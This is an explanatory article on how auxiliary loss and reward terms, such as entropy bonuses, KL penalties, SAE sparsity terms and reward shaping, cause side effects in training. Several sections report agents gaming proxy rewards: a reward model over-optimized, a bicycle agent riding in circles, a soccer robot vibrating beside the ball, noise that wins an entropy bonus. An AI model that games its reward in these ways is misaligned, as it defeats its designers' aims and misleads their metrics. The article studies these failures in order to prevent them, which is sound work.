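# Side effects of auxiliary objectives added to fix training failures

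## What auxiliary objectives are and which failures they are meant to fix

An auxiliary objective is an extra term that engineers add to a machine-learning system's loss or reward to prevent training failures. It supplements the primary objective, which is the loss or reward for the task the system is being trained to do, such as answering questions correctly. Training on the primary objective alone often fails in ways that recur across projects. Each of these failures is a training pathology, and engineers commonly respond by adding a small reward for whatever the failing runs lacked.

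In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to answer questions with a search tool. Over 250 steps, the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next words, fell from 0.188 to 0.070. Its attempts at each question became more alike, and learning stalled. Verma then added an entropy bonus, an auxiliary reward for spreading probability more evenly. A large bonus turned the output into incoherent noise, which satisfied the objective because noise has very high entropy. With a smaller bonus, the collapse returned.

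### The general form

Most such repairs have the same shape:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{primary loss} + \text{coefficient} \times \text{auxiliary term}$$

The coefficient is the number that sets the strength of the added term. When training maximizes a reward instead of minimizing a loss, the signs flip, so a bonus has a plus sign and a penalty has a minus sign.

Why the added term can do more than its job follows from how gradient training works. A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The loss scores the network's output on a batch of examples, and lower is better. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with a new batch, often many thousands of times. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum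 of the gradients, each step follows

$$\nabla L_{\text{total}} = \nabla L_{\text{primary}} + c\,\nabla L_{\text{aux}}$$

Nothing in this update limits the second part to repairing the failure. In general, it keeps acting after the failure has gone, and it acts on every parameter that affects the auxiliary term, including parameters unrelated to the failure. A side effect is any change that an auxiliary term causes in the trained system, other than the intended repair.

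The coefficient is also hard to choose. It "has no meaning on its own" (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, *Position*, 2025), because it weighs quantities that may come in different units, and a value that works on one task may fail on the next. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Jiang, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and found that entropy stayed under control with an entropy coefficient of 0.001 but exploded by step 40 with 0.005. In Mistral's report *Magistral* (2025), entropy fell on mathematics problems but rose too far on a mixture of mathematics and code, although the coefficient was the same for both.

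### Policies and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, a distribution over possible outputs. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and the reward as a number that typically arrives only once, when the answer is complete. Training raises the probability of outputs that scored well.

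The score can come indirectly from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy then trains against the reward model's scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the early recipe used roughly 10,000 examples to teach the question-and-answer format, 100,000 prompts for the reward model, and another 100,000 for the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests.

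A reward model only approximates what people like, so a policy can raise its score while its answers get worse, which is called reward over-optimization. Lambert's examples are repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. The most common defence is to penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy, a fixed earlier version of the model. This penalty requires a way to measure the distance between the two policies' output distributions.

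### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how evenly a single distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$$

With natural logarithms, a 50–50 split between two outcomes has an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.325, a 95–5 split 0.199 and a 99–1 split 0.056. The average per-token entropy of Verma's search agent therefore fell from about that of a 95–5 split to nearly that of a 99–1 split. Low entropy is fine when only one continuation is right, but it is a problem when many good outputs exist and the model puts nearly all its probability on a few of them, which is called mode collapse.

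Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. Let $P$ be the 90–10 split and $Q$ the 50–50 split. Then $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q) = 0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 = 0.368$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.511, so the divergence is only loosely a "distance". The KL penalty in RLHF usually puts the policy in training first and the reference policy second. Lambert explains that this order makes the penalty large when the policy in training puts a lot of probability where the reference policy put little.

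### Autoencoders and experts

Some auxiliary terms act on a network's internal representations instead of its outputs. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the input into an intermediate code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that code. In the classic version, the code is much smaller than the input, so the network has to compress the input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a code much larger than its input, of which only a few entries may be nonzero at once. Researchers use SAEs to study language models. The input is a vector of activations, the numbers a language model computes internally on the way to its next token, and the SAE rewrites that vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that each direction stands for something a person can recognize. One dictionary unit is a latent, and L0 is the average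 number of latents active on one input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard loss as

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $z$ the code. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the latents. It stands in for L0, which jumps in whole steps and so gives gradient training nothing to follow.

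In SAEs, many latents stop activating during training and then receive no gradient that could revive them. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens, and without mitigation they saw up to 90% dead latents. They then changed the encoder's initialization and added a revival loss, an auxiliary term that sends gradient to dead latents. In their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead. That run used both changes, so the low rate can't be attributed to the revival loss alone.

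The same SAE shows how a metric can overstate quality. One common score substitutes the SAE's reconstruction into the language model and measures how much of the damage caused by zeroing the activations this avoids. The SAE scored 98.2%, but zeroing is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. By another of Gao and colleagues' measures, the substitution left GPT-4 predicting text about as well as a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. Treating the 98.2% as near-perfect fidelity would be an example of a measurement artifact, a result of the training method or the metric that is mistaken for a property of the model or the data.

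A mixture-of-experts network splits some of its layers into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the network hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. In the typical failure, experts that get more tokens early on improve faster, so the router picks them more often and the rest go nearly unused.

### Failures and their usual patches

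| Failure | Usual patch | What the patch literally rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The policy becomes certain too early | Entropy bonus | Probability spread evenly over all tokens, sensible or not |
| The policy drifts from its starting point or over-optimizes the reward | KL penalty | Outputs that were already likely under the reference policy |
| Representations carry too little information | Reconstruction term | Details from which a decoder can rebuild a chosen target |
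| Latents never activate | Revival loss | Dead latents that account for error the live ones leave behind |
| Some experts go unused | Load-balancing loss | Equal traffic to every expert, whatever the text |
| Answers run too long | Length penalty | Fewer tokens |

The first column describes each problem in the terms people use when they judge a system, while the last column lists quantities that a program can compute from a batch. An answer that stops halfway through its reasoning scores very well on a length penalty, even though a person would call it incomplete.

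The reconstruction row needs the most explanation. In *Predictive Closure* (2026), the primary task was to predict representations of a sequence of images, and the encoder's code had only three dimensions, so it could not hold everything. To make the encoder keep information about one particular image, the researchers attached a decoder that rebuilt a 4 × 4 thumbnail of that image from the code, and added the decoder's error to the loss. They discarded the decoder before testing the encoder because they had only needed it for training.

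### What does not count

By one test, a term is auxiliary if nobody would still want it were the failure it addresses to disappear for some unrelated reason. The test also covers terms that help learning without addressing any particular failure. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella, 2026) uses "auxiliary learning" in this broader sense, to mean training on additional tasks to improve performance on a target task.

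An objective is a second goal, rather than an auxiliary objective, if the developer would want it even when training ran smoothly. Harmlessness is a second goal for a company that wants its model to be both helpful and harmless. You can't tell which kind an objective is from its formula alone, because it depends on why the developer added it. A length penalty is an auxiliary objective if it is there to stop rambling that training induced, but it is a goal if the developer just doesn't want to pay for long answers.

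A hard constraint sets a level that the solution must meet, such as "at least half of the parameters are zero", and rules out everything else. A penalty sets only how heavily a quantity is weighted relative to the main objective, so the level that training reaches isn't set in advance. When Ramirez and colleagues replicated an experiment with that 50% target, they needed seven full training runs to find a penalty coefficient that came close to it. An auxiliary penalty can also be adjusted during training to aim for a chosen level. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, the first work to apply RLHF to language models chose a target KL divergence and used a controller to raise or lower the coefficient of the KL term to hold it.

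Engineers can also repair a failure without changing the objective, by changing the architecture, the data or the rule for updating parameters. Verma eventually steadied the search agent's entropy with Clip-Cov, which restrains updates on the tokens that drive the collapse. Reinforcement learning for tool-using models has also moved toward this kind of fix. Lambert reports that the makers of the 2026 models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 trained without a KL penalty and instead masked out the gradient from tokens where the policy had drifted too far from the version that generated the text. Such changes can have side effects too, but they don't give training a new quantity to maximize. A change to the data can also add an auxiliary objective. InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, was trained partly on ordinary pretraining text to repair declines in performance on standard language benchmarks, and this counts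 as an auxiliary objective because the text was included through a weighted term in the objective.

### A borderline case: the sparsity penalty

The L1 penalty in an SAE is harder to classify, but it can be read as a fix for a known failure. Without pressure towards sparsity, an autoencoder whose code is larger than its input can simply copy the input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) justifies the penalty as a way to keep the SAE from learning "a simple identity mapping". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly says that the penalty stops the SAE from using many small values on every example.

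The other reading goes back to 1990s work on sparse coding, and *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) applies it to SAEs. Minimizing the SAE loss amounts to finding the most probable code given the data, where the reconstruction error corresponds to the likelihood and the penalty corresponds to a prior, $P(z) \propto \exp(-\lambda\|z\|_1)$. On this view, the sparsity term expresses the assumption that only a few concepts are present in any one activation. The purpose of training is to find those concepts, so the term can hardly be a patch for a training failure.

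Separating sparsity from the L1 term probably resolves this. Sparsity belongs to the goal, because an SAE without it is just a large autoencoder, while the L1 term is one means of getting it. Gao and colleagues replaced that term with TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so that *k* fixes L0 directly and the loss is reconstruction error alone. Their SAEs reconstructed better at equal sparsity, so the L1 term was auxiliary by the test above. Even sparsity is only part of the goal, since they note that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every input perfectly and still reveal no structure.

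How to respond to odd SAE features depends on which reading is correct. If the L1 penalty distorted the features, the distortion is a side effect, and TopK or a better coefficient may remove it. If the sparsity assumption is wrong for the data, neither change will fix the problem. Lubana and colleagues argue that the second explanation holds for language. Standard SAEs assume that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution at every point in a text, but the activations they measured grew more complex as the text went on. They propose a different prior that first separates out the part of each activation that can be predicted from the preceding text, then requires only the remainder to be sparse.

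## When an added term changes what the best solution is

Research on reward shaping in reinforcement learning has produced an exact result on when an added reward leaves the best solution unchanged. Reward shaping gives an agent extra reward for intermediate progress when the task's own reward comes too rarely to learn from. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and lands in a new state $s'$. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Shaping adds a bonus $F$ to the task reward $R$, so the agent trains on $R+F$ while its designers still care only about $R$.

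### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the optimal policies stay the same if the bonus has the form

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, is a function that assigns a number to each state. They also proved a converse: any other bonus that depends only on the transition will change the optimal policies in at least some environment.

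The first half has a short proof. Follow the agent through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up the discounted bonuses:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so the sum telescopes to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma<1$, the first term goes to zero as $T$ grows. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount. This preserves the whole ranking of policies, and Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

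The converse is that only potential-based bonuses are safe. Such a bonus works like height gained on a hill. Apart from discounting, an agent that returns to its starting state has gained nothing, whatever its route. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) turns this analogy into a formal theory in which the bonus is the gradient of the potential. If a bonus isn't potential-based, two routes between the same states can collect different totals. Someone can then choose a task reward under which the route with the smaller bonus is better, but by less than the gap between the bonuses, so the shaped agent takes the wrong route. The original converse allowed any transition rules. Jenner and colleagues showed that potentials remain the only safe bonuses even when the designer knows that certain transitions can't happen, provided that the agent could still have separate actions for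 reaching different next states.

### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose a goal worth 1 lies ten steps away and $\gamma = 0.99$. To help the agent, a designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each step towards the goal, with no penalty for a step back. An agent that walks straight to the goal earns 0.96 in bonuses and 0.91 for the goal itself, about 1.9 in total. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns the bonus on every second step, for a return of $0.1/(1-0.99^2)$, or about 5.0, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

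A potential-based bonus removes the loop's advantage. Let $\Phi(s)$ be $-0.1$ times the distance to the goal. The first step forward now earns $0.99\times(-0.9)-(-1.0)=0.109$, and the step back earns $-0.09$. If the loop repeats forever, its discounted bonuses add up to 1.0, which is $-\Phi(s_0)$. Walking directly to the goal and standing still forever also earn 1.0.

| Reward | Walk to the goal | Step back and forth forever |
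|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.91 | 0 |
| Plus 0.1 per step forward | 1.87 | 5.03 |
| Plus the potential-based bonus | 1.91 | 1.00 |

The gap between the two columns is 0.91 in the last row, just as it is in the first.

In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* reports that in their first experiments they rewarded driving towards the goal and did not punish driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and they recognized that their reward function favoured this. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts a similar problem that Ng and colleagues described in a soccer robot. The robot earned reward for touching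 the ball, so it learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate.

The converse half of the theorem is about all environments, so a bonus that isn't a potential can still be harmless in a particular one. If the agent above earns 0.02 per forward step instead of 0.1, the loop is worth 1.0 and the walk 1.1, so walking wins. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policies in a fixed environment, and potentials are only a small part of that set. Roughly, a change is safe if one can assign new values to the states so that the actions that used to be best, and only those, are still best. But this has to be checked for the specific environment. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the same bonus of 0.02 makes the loop worth 10.0 and the walk only 1.2, so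 the loop wins.

### Why entropy bonuses and KL penalties are different

An entropy bonus depends on how the policy distributes probability over actions in each state, and a KL penalty depends on how that distribution compares with the reference policy's. Neither is a difference between the potentials of two states, so their values don't cancel when added up over a trajectory. In a language model, for example, the sampled KL penalty at each token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for that token. These logarithms add up to the log-ratio for the whole answer, which varies from one answer to the next.

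An entropy bonus and a KL penalty both change the optimal policy. As Skalse and colleagues set out, the best policy under an entropy bonus gives every action some probability, and gives higher-value actions more. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted towards high reward. The results of Skalse and colleagues also imply that doubling every task reward, which does not affect which policies are optimal in ordinary reinforcement learning, changes the optimum under an entropy bonus because it has the same effect as halving the bonus's coefficient. Adding a potential-based bonus, by contrast, does not change the entropy-regularized optimum.

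Potential-based bonuses don't work for many repairs. When a language model finishes an answer, the potential of the final state has to be zero (for reasons given below), so the bonus adds the same total to every finished answer to a given prompt. It may speed up learning, but it can't make a short answer preferable to a long one, or a familiar answer preferable to a strange one. A length penalty has to move the optimum to work. So does a KL penalty that guards against an unreliable reward model, because engineers don't want the policy that maximizes that model's score. In these cases, engineers intend to move the optimum, and the side effects are any other changes that come with the move.

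The theorem also requires a task reward to which the bonus is added. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes adding a term to the task reward from replacing that reward with a learned substitute, and puts RLHF with a retrained reward model in the second group. For methods in that group, preserving the original task's optimum is undefined unless someone explicitly relates the substitute to the task.

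### Attempts to extend the guarantee

Researchers have tried to keep the guarantee while allowing more useful bonuses. Several of the extensions that Forbes and colleagues review deal with the two terms left over from the telescoping sum. In an episode that ends after $N$ steps, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. Grzes fixed this in 2017 by setting the final potential to zero. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials may also change over time. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan had already let the potential depend on the action. The leftover term is then $-\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between actions and can change which one looks best, so the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before it chooses.

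That correction is easy to get wrong. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to accept arbitrary advice, such as "+1 for moving right", by learning a potential from it during training. They argued that if the potential started at zero, the agent would need no correction. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found that this was wrong because the leftover term at each step is the current potential, and the initial one is correct only for the first step. They tested this on a two-by-two grid where the advice rewarded moving away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the shortest path, even when they raised the initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.5. With the right correction, the agent did find it. However, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, even when the advice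 was good. By the time the agent added the potential back, it had usually changed from the value that shaped the earlier rewards.

Their alternative is to fade the advice out. The agent learns the value of each action from the task reward alone. When choosing an action, it adds a separate estimate of how much the adviser would approve, multiplied by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over training. Once the weight is zero, the advice can't affect the optimum, however bad it was. This worked on the small grid with both good and bad advice, and it sped up learning on a larger grid and on a pole-balancing task. But the researchers chose how fast to fade the advice based on its quality, using 5 episodes for the bad adviser on the small grid and 50 for the good one, which isn't possible when the quality is unknown.

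Intrinsic rewards, which are bonuses an agent earns for things like novelty or surprise regardless of the task, are a harder case. They can badly distract the agent. In an experiment by Burda and colleagues, an agent rewarded for visiting places it could not predict became fixated on a simulated television showing random images. Forbes and colleagues' 2024 method keeps such bonuses from changing the best solution by subtracting them all at the end of the episode. It prevented bad policies in two small grid environments.

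Then, in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the same group tried the available methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents seldom find any by chance. The baseline was a plain novelty bonus with no guarantee. This bonus does have a side effect in the game, where agents tend to seek out danger and "dance with skulls". None of the existing optimum-preserving methods beat it:

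- Repayment at the end of the episode never scored a point. A debt repaid $N-1$ steps late has to grow by a factor of $1/\gamma^{N-1}$ to cancel in discounted terms. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a thousand steps that is a factor of about 23,000, and the final penalty swamps everything else.
- Repayment after a delay of one step, the best delay they found, still scored significantly below the plain bonus.
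- Fading the bonus to zero by the midpoint of training went well at first. The score then dropped quickly as the weight neared zero, and it never recovered.

The third result comes from one fading schedule in one game, so a slower fade might have done better. The theorem guaranteed that these agents' optimum had not moved, yet they ended up further from it than agents whose optimum had moved. The guarantee applies to the best policy, which training may never get near.

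Forbes and colleagues' own method leaves most of the novelty bonus in place. It changes the bonus only when the bonus would make an action look worthwhile that the task reward alone would not support, or the reverse. A version that phased in this correction beat the plain bonus over 20 runs ($p = 0.038$). The method's guarantee depends on good estimates of each action's value, and these estimates are poor early in training.

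### Fixed coefficients and constraints

Fading changes the strength of a term on a schedule that someone sets in advance. Another option is to let the strength respond to whether the failure is actually happening. Instead of minimizing $L_{\text{primary}} + c\,L_{\text{aux}}$, the engineer asks for the lowest primary loss subject to $L_{\text{aux}} \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an acceptable level. The usual way to train this is to minimize

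$$L_{\text{primary}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{aux}} - \varepsilon)$$

and to update the multiplier $\lambda$ along the way. It rises while $L_{\text{aux}}$ is above $\varepsilon$ and falls while $L_{\text{aux}}$ is below, but never goes under zero.

A one-parameter example shows the difference. Let the primary loss be $(x-m)^2$, so that the best $x$ for the task is $m$, and let the auxiliary term be $x^2$, which discourages large values. Compare a fixed coefficient of 0.5 with the constraint $x^2 \le 4$:

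| Best $x$ for the task alone | Result with coefficient 0.5 | Result with constraint | Multiplier reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 2 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the solution already met the limit, but the fixed penalty moved it anyway. In the last row, the penalty was too weak to keep $x$ within the limit. The penalty and the constraint agree in the middle row because a binding constraint acts like a penalty whose coefficient is found during training. So a constraint also moves the optimum, but only when it binds, and only as far as the limit requires.

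This is an advantage when the engineer knows what level is acceptable. It can avoid repeated tuning like the seven training runs Ramirez and colleagues used to hit a 50% sparsity target. It helps less when nobody knows the right level, since choosing $\varepsilon$ for an unfamiliar quantity may be no easier than choosing $c$. The multiplier also reacts late, so the term can overshoot and oscillate. And a constraint doesn't fix a badly chosen quantity. Noise earned Verma's search agent an entropy bonus, and it would satisfy a minimum-entropy constraint just as easily. The adaptive KL coefficient in early RLHF was similar, but it steered KL towards a target from both sides, whereas a constraint would only have set a ceiling. For intrinsic rewards, Chen and colleagues built a method in 2022 that turns the bonus up when the agent needs to explore and down when it doesn't, but Forbes and colleagues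 note that it doesn't guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

### Five routes to a side effect

Besides moving the optimum, an auxiliary term can change a trained system in at least four other ways, which call for different remedies.

When an added term moves the optimum, the best solution to the combined objective is no longer the best solution to the primary one, as in the loop example. Better training makes this worse, because a stronger learner finds the loop sooner. The remedy is to change the term's form or strength.

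A second possibility is that the code doesn't follow the gradient of the term as written. Suppose that in the ten-step walk, the potential starts at 0, rises by 0.2 per step to 1.8 just before the goal, and is zero at the goal, as it must be at the end of an episode. The last step then loses 1.8 in potential and gains 1 for the goal, a net $-0.8$. Under the correct formula, waiting next to the goal forever is worse, because it loses $1.8$ in total. But if a programmer leaves out $\gamma$ and writes $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, waiting loses nothing. The best policy is then to walk nine steps and stop, which someone who checked only the formula in the paper would think impossible.

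An added term can leave the optimum unchanged and be coded correctly, yet still interfere with learning. The exploding repayments in Montezuma's Revenge are a clear example, as is the corrected advice method that slowed agents down even when the advice was good. A term can also help learning without changing the optimum. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by Wiewiora that, for simple learners that store a value for each state and action in a table, a fixed potential is equivalent to starting with better initial values. In that setting, the bonus helps only by changing the path of learning. Klassen makes the related point that if the potential equals the optimal value of every state, the values left to learn are all zero.

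A designer can change one state in a table of values without affecting the others, but a neural network uses the same parameters for almost everything, so an auxiliary term has much wider effects. A penalty computed only on mathematics answers adjusts parameters that the network also uses to write letters and summaries, and the penalty doesn't measure the effect on those. That effect can be good, bad or too small to notice, and no analysis of the mathematics task's optimum will reveal it.

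Finally, the added term can make a metric misleading when the system is fine, or hide a problem when it isn't. If engineers plot total reward in the loop example, the curve climbs to 5.0 for an agent that never reaches the goal but stops at 1.9 for one that always does. Plotting the task reward separately would fix that. The problem is harder to fix when the term changes a quantity that engineers relied on as a warning sign. Low entropy is a useful sign of premature certainty in a model trained without an entropy bonus. Once training pushes entropy up directly, a healthy reading may mean that the policy has real alternatives, or only that it has learned to add some noise.

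These routes can combine. A single term might move the optimum slightly, affect another task through shared parameters, and raise the score that would have exposed the problem. It is still worth checking for each separately, since lowering a coefficient won't correct a missing $\gamma$, and correcting the plotted score won't make the bicycle agent reach its destination.

### The argument for concern

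The general case for worrying about auxiliary objectives has four premises: an auxiliary term is itself a proxy for what its designers want, training pushes the system to satisfy the proxy without serving that aim, the resulting change survives into the finished model, and the usual metrics don't reveal it. A term does lasting, unnoticed harm only if all four hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 41%. They are probably not independent, though, because designers are less likely to close a gap between the proxy and their aim when it is hard to see in the metrics.

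The first premise has exceptions, though it seems safe given how these terms arise. Engineers observe a failure in a system's behaviour and then write down something a program can compute, and how closely the two match varies a great deal. "This latent has not activated for 10 million tokens" is nearly a full description of a dead latent, whereas "this distribution has high entropy" is a poor description of having several good ideas. A correctly implemented potential is a stronger exception because its total is the same for every policy, so a learner gains nothing by pursuing it.

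One objection to the second premise is that real training stops far short of the optimum and most coefficients are small. The looping agent, for example, had no reason to loop at 0.02 per step. Even when looping would increase the return, the agent may not learn to do it, because it must first find the loop by chance. This objection is reasonable for weak learners and mild terms but gets weaker as training improves. It is also impossible to tell from a coefficient alone whether it is small enough, as the change from $\gamma = 0.99$ to $0.999$ showed.

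Whether the effect lasts depends partly on how training ends. Engineers can remove the term, discard the extra decoder or run a final phase on the primary objective alone. The primary gradient will then undo damage that lowers the primary score. But if two solutions score equally on the primary objective, its gradient won't push the model back towards the one that training would have found without the auxiliary term. Removing the term can also cause problems, as happened when the bonus faded in Montezuma's Revenge.

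The objection to the fourth premise is that people do notice these side effects. Randløv and Alstrøm could see a bicycle going round in circles, and Verma could see that the search agent's output was noise. Evaluating a model on the task itself, without the auxiliary term, reveals any side effect that lowers task performance. It can't reveal changes that the evaluation doesn't cover, such as how the model behaves on other tasks or whether its internal features mean what researchers take them to mean. For those changes, published examples are a biased guide to how common the problem is, because an effect has to be noticed before anyone can report it.

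## Entropy bonuses: from too little variety to noise

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy's probability on a few options too soon. Researchers call this entropy collapse, and it can happen even when several options are equally good. Suppose a model gives 30% of its probability to one correct answer, 20% to another correct answer and 50% to wrong ones. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0. The model computes a score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Basic policy-gradient training changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward, which here is 0.5. The first correct answer's score therefore rises by 0.15 units and the second's by only 0.10, just because the first was already more likely.

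This narrowing eventually stops the learning too. RLVR methods commonly sample a group of answers to each question and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. The difference is the answer's advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. When all the answers in a group are alike, they get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. The search agent in Verma's book stalled this way. The run didn't crash, and more steps only reinforced the narrowed policy.

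### The best policy under a bonus

The obvious repair is to pay the policy for entropy. If it chooses once among several actions with rewards $r_i$, and the bonus has strength $\alpha$, it maximizes

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \alpha\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total, so the derivative $r_i - \alpha(\log p_i + 1)$ must be the same for every action. Solving for $p_i$ gives

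$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

Actions with equal rewards get equal probabilities, so the two correct answers would stay equally likely, as intended. But every wrong action also gets some probability. If the right action earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the wrong one gets $e^{-1/\alpha}$ times the probability of the right one. At $\alpha = 0.1$ that factor is 1/22,026, so the combined probability of the wrong actions is negligible if there are nine but not if there are 99,999.

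| Bonus strength α | Right action among 10 | Right token among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.15% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.007% |

With 100,000 tokens to choose from, doubling the entropy bonus's weight $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.1 changes the highest-scoring policy from one that is almost always right to one that is mostly wrong. At 0.1, a policy that picks tokens uniformly at random scores 1.15, nearly all of it from the bonus, while a policy that always picks the right token scores 1. With ten actions, the same change makes almost no difference.

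The bonus has worked well in settings with few actions. Williams and Peng added an entropy term to an early policy-gradient algorithm in 1991. A3C, a 2016 Google DeepMind method that trains with many copies of an agent in parallel, used one on Atari games, which have at most 18 actions. Soft actor-critic, introduced in 2018 and widely used for simulated robots, counts entropy as part of the return, and a later version adjusts $\alpha$ during training to hold a target entropy. Jiang and colleagues point out that the standard robot tasks have three to six continuous controls and last up to about a thousand steps.

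Mistakes also tend to do less harm in Atari games than in text generation. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Atari, where a random move usually leaves the game in a valid state and may even earn a reward, with language models, which choose among about 150,000 tokens. At most points in a text, nearly all of those tokens would be nonsense.

### Accumulation over long answers

A language model also collects the bonus at every token, while the task reward usually arrives once. The highest possible entropy over 100,000 tokens is $\log 100{,}000$, or 11.5. If the training code sums the bonus over a 1,000-token answer with $\alpha = 0.005$, pure noise earns

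$$0.005 \times 1{,}000 \times 11.5 \approx 58$$

against a task reward of 1. If only one 1,000-token answer were correct, $\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.00009 before the best policy gave that answer even half of its probability. Real questions have many correct wordings, but this hardly changes the result, because the number of possible strings is so much larger.

Averaging the bonus over tokens instead of summing it helps if the code leaves the task term alone, because noise then scores at most 0.058, far less than the right answer. If the code divides both terms by the length of the answer, their ratio is unchanged, and noise is still optimal.

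The objective stated by Jiang and colleagues averages the bonus, yet entropy still exploded in their run with a coefficient of 0.005. Accumulated reward therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the path of learning probably matters too. If the model is certain of one token, moving 1% of its probability to a single sensible alternative raises the entropy to 0.056, but spreading that 1% evenly over 99,999 other tokens raises it to 0.171, which earns a bonus about three times as large. Jiang and colleagues add that a strange token makes the next one harder to predict, so uncertainty can compound as the answer continues. Once every answer in a group is incoherent, they all fail and all advantages are zero, so the task reward no longer steers the model towards coherent answers, while the bonus still favours higher entropy.

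Even a small probability of choosing an invalid token can ruin a long answer. Huang and colleagues note that if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability at each token goes to invalid choices, the chance of generating $T$ tokens without an invalid one is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that chance is 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512 and 1.7% for 4,096. This is too pessimistic for models that can correct their mistakes, but it explains why the same noise might be harmless in a short answer but ruin a long one.

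### What happened in training runs

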